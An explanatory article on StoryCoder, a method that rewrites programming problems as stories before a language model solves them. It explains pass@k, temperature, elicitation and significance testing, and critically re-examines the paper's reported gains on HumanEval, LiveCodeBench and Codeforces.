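# Rewriting programming tasks as stories, and what prompt-dependent scores say about an AI model's ability

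## How a coding score is produced

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. Companies and researchers measure how well such a model writes software by giving it programming problems, testing the programs it returns, and counting how many pass. The count depends on the model, the wording of the problems, the number of attempts, and settings that are rarely reported next to the final score. A model may fail a problem in its standard wording but solve it when someone retells it as a story. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) reported higher scores from such retellings on three widely used sets of problems.

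### From problem to verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, and a set of problems to test it. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. The prompt, the text the model receives, contains the function's first line, that one-sentence description and three examples. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12. Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in even positions, and both are odd.

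The model continues the text until it writes something that marks the end of the function, such as the start of another function. A grading program then runs the completed code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and checks its outputs against a hidden list of tests. The code passes only if it gets every test right. A program that counted positions from one would pick out 8 and 1, return 1, and fail. The grader does not compare the code with a reference solution, because many different programs are correct. Chen and colleagues found that a standard measure of textual similarity often rated wrong programs above right ones.

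A program can pass the tests and still be wrong. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that scores sometimes fell by up to 8% when another group wrote more tests for the same problems.

The same prompt can also yield a different program each time. The largest Codex model passed the odd-numbers problem with a probability of 0.17 per attempt. The probability was 0.9 on an easier problem, adding one to each element of a list, and 0.005 on a harder one, decoding a scrambled string.

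### pass@k

A coding score has to be reported with the number of attempts allowed per problem. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over problems. With one attempt, this is pass@1. The same Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

If a tester knew the true chance p of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the scrambled string, with p at 0.005, a hundred attempts give about 0.39. In practice testers have to estimate p from samples. They could draw k programs and see whether any passes, but that gives a bare yes or no for each problem, and the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

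1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The denominator counts every possible group of k programs from the n samples, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. The fraction is the share of groups with no success in them. Subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one.

Suppose the model writes ten programs for the odd-numbers problem and two pass, about as many as expected from a probability of 0.17. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups, 56 of which contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler expression would give 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because its estimates are too low on average. The error shrinks as n grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)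 still presents the 2021 estimator as the standard one, but for 50 passes in 200 samples it puts pass@10 at about 0.94, which is the shortcut's value rather than the formula's 0.948.

If n equals k, the advantage disappears, because the formula returns 1 when any program passed and 0 when none did, just as the noisy count does. In their main comparison, Jang and colleagues drew ten programs per problem and reported pass@10, so n equaled k.

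The measure also assumes that someone uses the tests to pick out a correct program. A programmer using the model as an assistant usually has no such tests and must choose one program without them. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, produced at least one correct program in a hundred samples for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability yielded a correct program for 44.5%, and generating only one sample did so for 37.7%.

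### Temperature

A setting called temperature affects how much the attempts differ from one another. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, the basic method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

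If a model gives one continuation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 changes these to 0.88 and 0.12. A program contains many such choices, and the effect compounds. With ten identical, independent choices, the model would pick the more likely option every time in about 0.6% of samples at temperature 1 and 29% at temperature 0.2. Samples at the lower temperature are still independent, but they come from a narrower range of programs. If the more likely options lead to a wrong program, further attempts will mostly repeat the mistake.

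The best temperature depends on what the tester wants to measure. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where varied attempts help because only one has to work. Jang and colleagues sampled their programs at 0.2 and scored them on ten attempts, which matters when judging how strong their comparison with plain repeated sampling is.

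### Three sets of problems

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues built for Codex, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Some are comparable to simple interview questions for programming jobs. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had learned from public code on the website GitHub, which already had solutions to many existing exercises. *StoryCoder* uses 105 of the 164 problems, leaving out those without usable examples.

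A public problem and its solution may soon appear in a model's training data, and the model may then simply reproduce the answer. To avoid this, Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench from problems on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. They record when each problem appeared and test a model only on problems newer than its training data. Their concern was reasonable, because the scores of one DeepSeek model dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. Each problem comes with a statement, example inputs and outputs, and an average of about 17 hidden tests. Where a site kept its own tests private, the team used a language model to write programs that generate test inputs. *StoryCoder* uses the 175 problems from AtCoder and LeetCode dated January to April 2025.

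Codeforces is one of those contest sites, and researchers also use its archive directly. A problem there typically gives a task, the input and output formats, a few examples, and limits on time and memory, so a program with correct logic can still fail if it is too slow. In a copy of the archive on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, difficulty ratings run from 800 to 3,500. *StoryCoder* uses 265 Codeforces problems with short statements and ratings of 2,000 or more. LiveCodeBench draws only on the easier Codeforces contests, labels problems rated above 1,000 "hard", and includes none rated above 1,300.

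### Percentage points and relative gains

Scores on these sets are percentages. A change in score is commonly given either in percentage points, which is the difference between the two scores, or as a relative gain, which is that difference divided by the starting score. In an example from Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point*, inflation falls from three to two per cent, a drop of one percentage point, or 33.3 per cent.

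Similar gains can look very different depending on how they are reported. In *StoryCoder*, the eight openly available models averaged 81.31% on HumanEval with repeated sampling and 89.76% with stories, a rise of 8.45 percentage points and a relative gain of 10%. On Codeforces, the same models rose from 18.96% to 28.58%, which is only slightly more in points (9.62) but a relative gain of 51%. The share of failures removed was larger on HumanEval, at 45% compared with 12% on Codeforces. The same rise in points gives a larger relative gain when the starting score is low, so readers need the starting scores to compare gains.

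### Performance, ability and elicitation

All the figures above describe performance, meaning what a model scored on certain problems with a certain prompt, temperature and number of attempts. People usually want to know about ability, or what the model can do more generally. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, reports that this term has no agreed definition. One proposal in the survey is to state the range of inputs that each claim of ability covers. For example, a model might be able to add whole numbers but not all numbers. By that standard, a model that solves a problem as a story but fails it in contest wording has the ability only for some wordings. The survey also distinguishes a model that cannot do a task from one that fails because it did not interpret the request as intended, although a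 benchmark records both as failures.

Testers try to separate the two cases by elicitation, which is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, testers can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a Python interpreter, generate many answers and keep the best, or build a scaffold, which is software that takes the model through repeated steps. Elicitation can also include fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), argues that testers who use a prompt that suits a model badly learn little about what the model could do with a suitable one. The Network also warns of the opposite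 error, tuning methods too closely to one set of tasks.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with a stated amount of further elicitation. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends estimating what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", and a companion study by METR (2024) reports such gaps in percentage points. The amount must be stated because testers can always try one more technique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that there is no clear point at which to stop, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have reached a model's best. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing, and weaker still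 if nobody knows how the testers obtained it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim without its test settings describes only a testing configuration. In the studies they audited of models that can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether this feature was on.

Both the Institute and the Network describe elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities, but unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. *Foundational Challenges* gives the example of a model that can add but not multiply. If a prompt fully explains how to multiply by repeated addition, and the model then multiplies correctly, it is unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or taught one. METR offers a useful distinction, though it describes its categories as informed guesses. It counts a failure as spurious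 if one piece of general advice, added to every prompt, removes it, and as real if the model needs a hint specific to the task.

When writing a new story for each problem raises a model's score, the stories may have brought out an ability the model already had, or they may have supplied part of the solution. They may also have only changed which programs the model produced. Ten attempts spread across several stories may vary more than ten attempts at one fixed text, and that variety can raise pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is correct.

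## How a programming problem is turned into a story

Jang and colleagues call their method narrative reformulation. One model, the rewriter, turns a programming problem into a story meant to keep its task, limits and examples. Another, the solver, writes the program, and the tests measure the solver's ability. Jang and colleagues tested three commercial models in a same-model setting, in which one model does both jobs. For the eight openly available models, they used a cross-model setting, in which the solver works from stories another model wrote.

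### Instructions to the rewriter

The rewriter receives the problem inside one long prompt. It first decides which of eight categories fits the problem best. Five are types of algorithm: dynamic programming, greedy methods, sorting and searching, graph algorithms, and string algorithms. The other three are data structures, mathematics (including number theory), and problems that mainly require simulating or implementing a described process. The rewriter then chooses a genre that suits the algorithm. The prompt contains no list of genres. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini tended to choose fantasy adventures, while Claude-3.5-Haiku tended to choose mathematical mysteries.

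The story has three parts. The task overview gives the background and the goal. The constraints section covers input sizes, permitted values and rules, and turns any time limit into a restriction in the story's world. The last part retells the example inputs and outputs as events in that world. The rewriter must keep every constraint, goal and example.

Two of the instructions are in tension. In the task overview, the "selected algorithm should be introduced naturally", its logic should be explained as part of the setting, and it should also shape the constraints. Yet the prompt ends with "Do not attempt to solve the problem or provide any code." Finding a suitable algorithm is a large part of solving many contest problems, but the story gives the solver the rewriter's choice and some account of how it applies. The rewriter can obey both instructions only if "solve" means writing out the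 finished solution. The extra information may be a hint, and a wrong choice of algorithm category could mislead the solver.

### From stories to programs

The rewriter produces five stories per problem at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the programs, and each story can have its own algorithm and genre. Jang and colleagues' published software then removes the two lines that state the category and the genre, so the solver sees the name of the algorithm only if it also appears in the prose. Jang and colleagues also tried a version of the prompt without the algorithm and genre sections.

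The solver receives each story twice, once alone and once with the original problem, which makes ten prompts and ten programs per problem. The grader uses the original tests, so a program has to accept the original input format whatever names the story uses.

Some models did not always follow the instructions for rewriting problems as stories. Jang and colleagues rejected a story if it had fewer than 50 tokens, if it ran to almost the maximum length (usually because the model was repeating itself), or if it lacked one of the required parts. One rejected story ended by repeatedly stating that the transformed narrative followed. Every story from the three commercial models passed, while the pass rate for the open models ranged from 36.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96.0% for Gemma 2 27B. These checks cover only a story's form, so a story could change a rule of the problem and still pass.

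### The robot and the coins

The fullest example in the paper starts from LeetCode's *Maximum Amount of Money Robot Can Earn*, which the site rates as medium difficulty. A robot crosses a grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving only right or down. Each cell holds a number. If the number is zero or more, the robot gains that many coins. If it is negative, a robber steals that many. The robot can neutralise robbers in at most two cells, and the program must return the largest total the robot can finish with, which may be negative. The first example uses this grid:

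```
0   1  -1
1  -2   3
2  -3   4
```

Without neutralising a robber, the robot can earn at most 7, by going along the top row and down the right side (0 + 1 − 1 + 3 + 4). If it neutralises one, it can earn 8. In LeetCode's explanation, the robot goes right to the 1, down to the middle cell, where it neutralises the robber, then right to the 3 and down to the 4. The second example is a grid of two rows and three columns with 10 in every cell, and the answer is 40.

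Trying every route works for small grids, but the limits allow 500 rows and 500 columns, and a grid of that size has roughly 10^299 routes. Dynamic programming avoids this search by solving each smaller problem once and storing the answer for reuse. Here, each smaller problem is to find the best total for one combination of row, column and number of neutralisations. There are at most 500 × 500 × 3 = 750,000 combinations.

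Gemini-2.5-Flash rewrote the problem as a science-fiction mission in the year 2342, with a robot called "Pathfinder Unit 7" recovering resources from a ruined city. Nearly everything has a direct counterpart:

| Original problem | Story |
|---|---|
| Robot | Pathfinder Unit 7 |
| Grid of m rows and n columns | Grid Sector Alpha-9, with the same dimensions |
| Top-left and bottom-right corners | Deployment point and extraction zone |
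| Moves right or down | Moves east or south |
| Coins to collect | Aetherium Crystals, which add energy |
| Robbers | Scavenger Bots, which drain energy |
| Neutralising robbers in at most two cells | A Disruptor Field that works on up to two bots |
| Largest total, possibly negative | Largest net gain of Aetherium, possibly an energy debt |
| At most 500 rows and columns, values from −1,000 to 1,000 | The same numbers, as sector sizes and amounts of energy |
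| Two worked examples | The same grids and answers, as reports from two missions |

The rewriter also named an algorithm, which LeetCode's statement does not do. The task overview ends by calling the mission "a classic dynamic programming puzzle". The accompanying explanation is thin, because its phrase "making optimal choices at each step" would equally describe a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best-looking next move. A robot that moves this way can miss a high-value cell that lies beyond a low-value one.

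### The faulty program and the correct one

Gemini-2.5-Flash was also the solver in this example. It wrote a faulty program from the original wording and a correct one from the story. Both programs use dynamic programming.

The faulty program works out the best total from each cell to the end of the route. Let v be the number in the current cell, and let next(k) be the best total available from the cell below or to the right with k neutralisations left. When v is negative and k is at least 1, a correct program of this type, such as the one in Doocs' *3418. Maximum Amount of Money Robot Can Earn*, a page of community solutions, takes the larger of

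v + next(k)  and  next(k − 1)

The first option accepts the loss and the second spends a neutralisation so that the cell costs nothing. The faulty program instead takes the larger of

v + next(k)  and  −v + next(k − 1)

Since v is negative, −v is a gain, so neutralising a robber who would have stolen two coins earns the robot two coins, and the program returns 10 on the first example instead of 8. Two smaller faults are that the program lets a route end early if the remaining cells would lower the total, and that it never neutralises a robber in the final cell.

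The program written from the story works forwards. For each cell, it stores the best total on arrival with zero, one or two Disruptor Fields used. At a Scavenger Bot, it can either subtract the loss or carry the earlier total over unchanged and count one more field as used. In the first example, the totals at the final cell are 7 with no fields, 8 with one and 5 with two, so the program returns 8.

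According to Jang and colleagues, the story helped by making the route rules, the choices and the overall goal explicit, which guided the model to the right table of smaller problems. But the faulty program already kept track of the row, the column and the neutralisations left, so the model did not need the story to choose dynamic programming. The program got the effect of neutralising wrong, although the original wording is clear that the robot avoids the theft, and the running total in the first example stays at 1. The story may have contributed nothing, because the paper shows one program for each wording and another attempt at the original might have succeeded.

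Jang and colleagues also asked the model to solve a plain paraphrase of the problem, and the resulting program failed in a similar way. It lets the robot use both neutralisations on the same robber. The first cancels the loss and the second turns it into a gain, so this program also returns 10 on the first example. Running either faulty program on that example would have revealed the mistake.

### Why a story might help

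Jang and colleagues took the idea from research on human thinking. They cite the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who argued in 1983 that people reason by building mental models, which are representations of the essential relations in a situation. A contest problem states its goal, rules and limits on separate lines, and a story might combine them into one situation that is easier to represent.

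They also cite *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), which describes how people use analogy to carry knowledge from one domain to another by matching the relations within each. The rules for this matching depend on how the knowledge is structured, not on what it is about. By this account, crystals can stand in for coins without resembling them if the relations match. A bot drains energy as a robber steals coins, and a Disruptor Field cancels the drain as neutralising cancels the theft.

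This research gives only limited support to the method. In the experiments reviewed in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article *Analogy*, people gained insight into a new problem from an earlier case they already understood. The rewriter has just invented Pathfinder Unit 7's mission, and it poses the same unsolved question as the original task, so it is not a case of this kind. Early researchers also concluded that people tend to recall earlier cases with similar surface features and overlook those with similar relations, although others later disputed this. If language models behaved the same way, a new setting could hinder recall of a useful case as easily as help it. The original task, in which a robot collects coins on a grid, already looks like many textbook exercises in dynamic programming, and a new setting could obscure that resemblance.

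Jang and colleagues give three further reasons that concern language models directly. The first is that models learn mostly from descriptive and story-like text, so a story should be closer to their training data than a terse problem statement. They express this as average negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The value is 0.69 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. Jang and colleagues expect lower values for stories than for the original problems, but they don't present this as a measured result. Even if they are right, a model can predict a text well and still fail to solve the problem it poses.

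Their second reason is that a story organises scattered rules in a way that helps the model recognise the right type of algorithm. Any such benefit is hard to separate from the effect of the prompt's instruction to introduce the algorithm. Their third reason is that a story moves forward in steps, which may encourage the model to reason in steps and take fewer wrong shortcuts.

### Story of Thought

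Sadiri Javadi, Trippas and colleagues had already used stories for science questions in *Can Stories Help LLMs Reason?* (2025). They tested their method, Story of Thought, on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and on 515 problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

The method has three steps. The model first acts as an "explorer" and collects subject areas and knowledge that clarify the question. It then writes an explanation for a non-expert, using five techniques: revealing information gradually, exploring several approaches, analogy, reasoning from similar situations, and metaphor. The prompts for both steps include an instruction not to answer the question. Finally, the model receives the question, the answer options and the explanation, and gives its answer.

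Sadiri Javadi and colleagues also tested the models with only the notes they had collected in the first step, without the story. On the graduate-level questions, GPT-4 scored 34.7% when asked directly, 40.9% with the notes and 49.0% with the story. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 39.5%, 49.0% and 51.0%. The notes alone produced most of Llama's gain but less than half of GPT-4's. In all these runs the correct answer was the first option. When the researchers moved it to second place, Llama's scores dropped to 31.3%, 42.4% and 45.4%, so the scores depended partly on the position of the answer, but the story still gave the highest score.

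Story of Thought adds its explanation to the question, so the solver always sees both. In *StoryCoder*, half of the prompts contain only the story, so if the rewriter drops a limit or alters a rule, the solver has no other text to check it against. A programming problem also leaves less room for error than a multiple-choice question, because the program must handle every permitted input and return its answer in the right format. This is why Jang and colleagues gave constraints and examples their own parts of the story. They also replaced the open-ended search for background knowledge with a choice among eight kinds of algorithm.

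### A lighter wrapper

A rewriter can also add a story and leave most of the technical text alone. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench, as one of several changes to test whether models still solve a problem when its presentation changes. They told the rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, to write "an engaging story or programming narrative" that preserves the problem's logic, and to leave the sections for input, output, explanation, examples and constraints unchanged. They did not ask it to choose or explain an algorithm.

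For the robot problem, this prompt would have the rewriter keep both example grids and the numerical limits word for word, and nothing in it would lead the rewriter to mention dynamic programming. The rules for moving and neutralising would be more at risk of changing, because LeetCode puts them in the opening description, which the rewriter turns into a story.

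## What the StoryCoder experiment measured

Jang and colleagues compared two ways of using ten attempts at a programming problem. In the baseline, repeated sampling, all ten attempts used the original statement. In the story condition, each attempt used one of the ten prompts made from the five stories. The solver ran at the same low temperature in both conditions.

### Models and problems

The three closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, were Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku. Each used stories it had written itself. The eight open models, with 6.7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), all used stories written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was much better at programming than they were. With repeated sampling, it solved 60.0% of the Codeforces problems, while the open models averaged 19.0%.

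The story condition used more computation than the other condition. Writing the stories raised its total to fifteen generated texts per problem, compared with ten, and half of its prompts contained the problem twice.

Many of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems, 112 from AtCoder and 63 from LeetCode, probably had some story in them already. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo et al., 2026) classified 74.0% of AtCoder statements and 21.2% of LeetCode statements as narrative in style. The criteria were a concrete subject, a goal set in a context, and sentences not needed to solve the task. If those rates hold for the 175 problems, about 96 were already narrative, and for these the experiment compared one story with a more elaborate one.

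Jang and colleagues do not mention a date limit for the Codeforces problems, so the models may have seen some of them in training. This would affect both conditions, but perhaps not equally, because a story replaces wording that a model may have memorised.

### Scores with ten attempts

The average pass@10 scores, with the three closed and eight open models kept apart, were as follows:

| Models | Problems | Repeated sampling (%) | Stories (%) | Rise (points) | Relative gain (%) |
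|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | HumanEval | 92.70 | 94.92 | 2.22 | 2.4 |
| Closed | LiveCodeBench | 45.71 | 50.67 | 4.96 | 10.9 |
| Closed | Codeforces | 48.68 | 56.36 | 7.68 | 15.8 |
| Open | HumanEval | 81.31 | 89.76 | 8.45 | 10.4 |
| Open | LiveCodeBench | 26.36 | 32.22 | 5.86 | 22.2 |
| Open | Codeforces | 18.96 | 28.58 | 9.62 | 50.7 |

Stories raised the score in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and problem set, by widely varying amounts. Gemma 2 9B went from solving 67 of the 105 HumanEval problems to solving 87, while Mistral-Small 24B solved only two more of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems. The two exceptions were on HumanEval, where Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the same with and without stories and GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 101 problems to 99. Both models had almost no room to improve. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which tested Codeforces problems in several formats, suggests that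 extra narrative can add noise and slightly lower accuracy when a model can already solve the problem.

Jang and colleagues also tried two prompts that ask for reasoning before code. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps, and a structured version asks for those steps in terms of sequences, branches and loops. For the open models, both prompts produced averages within 1.3 points of those from repeated sampling. For the closed models, both lowered the average on all three sets. The largest drop was for Claude-3.5-Haiku on Codeforces, from 47.17% to 19.62% with chain-of-thought. Jang and colleagues say such prompts often produce unstructured explanations that are poorly suited to programming. A drop that large could also come from the format of the answers, for example if the grading software failed to separate the code from the explanation.

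StoryCoder concludes that stories outperform every baseline for every model and problem set, which slightly overstates the results. On HumanEval, structured chain-of-thought scored higher than stories for GPT-4.1-mini (95.24% against 94.29%) and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B (95.10% against 94.29%). Ordinary chain-of-thought matched stories for Mistral-Small on LiveCodeBench.

### The 18.7% average gain

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 18.7%. Jang and colleagues do not show the calculation, but the mean of the six relative gains in the table reproduces it:

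(2.4 + 10.9 + 15.8 + 10.4 + 22.2 + 50.7) / 6 = 18.7

The same six rises average about 6.5 percentage points, so the 18.7% figure doesn't mean that the models solved another 18.7% of the problems when given stories.

Almost half of the 18.7% mean relative gain comes from the open models on Codeforces, where the starting score was lowest. The other five relative gains average 12.3%. The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after the relative gain is calculated. Averaging first gives 52.3% for the six baseline scores and 58.8% for the six story scores, a relative gain of 12.4%.

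The grouping gives three closed models as much weight as eight open ones, but this did not inflate the figure. Averaging all eleven models within each problem set, then averaging the three relative gains, gives 19.8%, or 7.2 points.

### Fewer attempts

The advantage of stories depended on the number of attempts. Jang and colleagues plotted pass@k for every k from 1 to 10 and found that stories outperformed repeated sampling except when k was small, around 1 to 4. As k increased further, the gain shrank on HumanEval but kept growing on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces.

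A method can raise pass@10 without raising pass@1 if it spreads the same number of correct programs over more problems. Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. With the original wording, it solves the first in all ten attempts and the second in none. With stories, it solves each problem in five attempts. Half of all the programs are correct in both cases, so pass@1 is 50%. But pass@10 is 50% for the original wording and 100% for the stories.

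The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that rewriting a task as a story will help a programmer who wants one program and has no tests for choosing among ten. The result matters more for someone who can check many candidates automatically.

In the baseline, more attempts at the original statement added little. For five of the eight open models, ten attempts solved no more HumanEval problems than five did. Across all eight, going from five attempts to ten added an average of 0.6 points on HumanEval, 1.1 on LiveCodeBench and 3.4 on Codeforces. More varied attempts could have made the baseline harder to beat.

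Jang and colleagues also report pass@5 separately for the five prompts that contained only a story and the five that added the original statement:

| Models | Problems | Repeated sampling (%) | Story alone (%) | Story with original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | HumanEval | 92.04 | 92.70 | 94.60 |
| Closed | LiveCodeBench | 43.45 | 44.38 | 45.52 |
| Closed | Codeforces | 43.83 | 44.53 | 45.91 |
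| Open | HumanEval | 80.72 | 83.57 | 87.74 |
| Open | LiveCodeBench | 25.29 | 28.14 | 30.00 |
| Open | Codeforces | 15.58 | 21.37 | 21.74 |

The relative gain here, calculated the same way as the 18.7% gain for ten attempts, is 9.4% for stories alone and 13.2% for stories with the original task. The average gains are 2.3 and 4.1 percentage points, respectively. For the closed models, which wrote their own stories, a story alone added less than one percentage point on every set.

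Some scores fell sharply when models were given only the stories. On Codeforces, Claude-3.5-Haiku's pass@5 score was 44.61% with repeated sampling, 32.45% with stories alone, and 48.68% with the original statement added. Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score fell from 79.05% to 57.14% with stories alone and recovered only to 75.24% with the original added. The main pass@10 comparison doesn't show these drops because it pools story and original prompts. In that comparison, Claude-3.5-Haiku's Codeforces score rises from 47.17% to 50.95%.

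GPT-4.1-mini showed the opposite pattern on Codeforces. It scored 34.64% with repeated sampling, 42.27% with stories alone and only 35.47% with stories plus the original statement. Jang and colleagues suggest that parts of the original statement can distract a model or encourage a wrong shortcut. That could explain the GPT-4.1-mini result but not the Claude-3.5-Haiku one, where the original statement helped a great deal. Stories that left out a rule or a detail of the input format would produce the Claude-3.5-Haiku pattern, but the scores alone cannot show whether this happened.

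### Longer problem statements

Jang and colleagues included only problems with short statements in the main Codeforces set to keep the experiment affordable. To test longer statements, they drew 128 problems at random from those above the length limit and again compared ten attempts per condition.

Gemini-2.5-Flash's score rose 18 points, from 35.94% (46 problems solved) to 53.91% (69 solved), compared with a rise of 7.5 points on the short statements. All eight open models improved too. Their average rose from 6.74% to 12.30%, and Llama 3.1 8B went from solving no problems to solving four.

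The relative gain is therefore 82% for the open models and 50% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the open models solved only about seven more problems per model, while Gemini solved 23 more. The Gemini result is more informative because it is the largest rise in points for any closed model, and because Gemini wrote its own stories, so a stronger rewriter cannot explain the gain.

### Newer models

Jang and colleagues also tested three models that were new when they wrote the paper. They tested these models only on LiveCodeBench, with five attempts and prompts that included both the story and the original statement.

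| Model | Repeated sampling (%) | Story with original (%) | Extra problems solved, of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview | 61.14 | 61.71 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.43 | 53.71 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.14 | 66.86 | 3 |

The average rise is 1.5 points. Jang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method works for the latest models. The scores are compatible with that, since all three went up, but the gains are very small. They are not much smaller than those of the three older closed models, which gained an average of 2.1 points on the same measure. These gains differ from the headline figure mostly because the headline figure includes open models, ten attempts and Codeforces.

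The problems in this set were new to the older models, but they may not be new to models released in 2026. They come from contests held between January and April 2025, early enough for the problems and their solutions to have entered the newer models' training data.

### Sampling error

The standard error is the usual measure of how much a score would vary if someone drew different problems of the same kind or ran the model again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of the 164 problems in HumanEval. The same formula gives 3.8 points for a score of 53% on 175 problems. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench with stories, which is barely larger than the standard error of a single score.

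This overstates the uncertainty, because both conditions used the same problems. The difference in scores comes only from fail-to-pass problems, which the model solves only with stories, and pass-to-fail problems, which it solves only with the original wording. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats McNemar's test as the natural choice for such data. The test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of these problems were equally likely to fall into either group. By convention, researchers call a result significant if that probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

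Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 93 LiveCodeBench problems with repeated sampling and 100 with stories. Several splits could produce the net gain of seven:

| Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-fail | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 |

The gain is therefore significant only if the model failed at most one problem as a story that it had solved in its original form. Jang and colleagues report the totals but not the counts for the two groups, so we can't tell whether the gain is significant.

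None of the three newer models' results can be significant on its own, however the net gain splits between problems gained and lost. Even with no losses, a net gain of five problems has a p-value of 0.063, so significance at the 0.05 level requires a net gain of at least six. These models had net gains of one, four and three.

The Codeforces results are firmer. With stories, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 20 more of the 265 problems with short statements, which is significant unless more than about 90 of them switched between solved and unsolved. It solved 23 more of the 128 problems with long statements. That gain would be significant even if the model had failed all 46 problems it solved with the original wording and solved 69 new ones (p ≈ 0.04).

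A significance test can also miss a real effect. If 10% of the problems in a set of 175 switch between solved and unsolved, the difference in scores must be about 6.7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The open models' average rise on LiveCodeBench was smaller, at 5.9 points. Model comparisons often have this weakness. By the same 80% standard, *Resolution Diagnostics* found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on one public leaderboard rested on gaps too small for the benchmarks to detect reliably.

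The results from all eleven models are better evidence than those from any one. They are not independent, since all the models were given the same problems and eight were given the same stories. But scores rose in 31 of 33 comparisons, and chance is a poor explanation for that. It is reasonable to accept that this procedure beats ten low-temperature attempts at the original wording, though the size of the gain for any one model is uncertain by several points.

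The paper also reports two different baseline scores for the same model and problem set. In the main comparison, Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 53.14% on LiveCodeBench with repeated sampling. In a later comparison, which tests stories written without the algorithm and genre sections, that baseline score is 49.71%. The story score is 57.14% both times, so the gain is seven or thirteen problems, depending on the baseline. Jang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

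The lower figure is also below the 50.16% reported for five attempts. Ten attempts cannot solve fewer problems than five taken from the same ten, so at least one of these figures comes from another run or is a mistake. If both ten-attempt baselines are genuine, repeating the baseline changed the result by six problems, nearly as many as the stories added in the main comparison.

The open models' Codeforces averages also differ between these comparisons, but the rise is similar. In one, the average goes from 18.96% at baseline to 28.58% with stories, a rise of 9.6 points. In the other, it goes from 18.01% to 27.41%, a rise of 9.4 points.

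### Follow-up work

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, lists StoryCoder among the prompting methods. A partial replication would not be difficult, because Jang and colleagues published software that writes stories with a Gemini, GPT or Claude model and saves them in a format that LiveCodeBench's grading software accepts. A team repeating the experiment could report which problems went from fail to pass or from pass to fail, and use problems from contests held after the models were trained.

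Two later experiments tried other kinds of rewriting on newer models. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, on mathematics, logic and code. Its rewrites split a problem into smaller goals, presented it as a different type of task, or removed surface detail, which is close to the opposite of adding a story. Each model had one attempt per wording.

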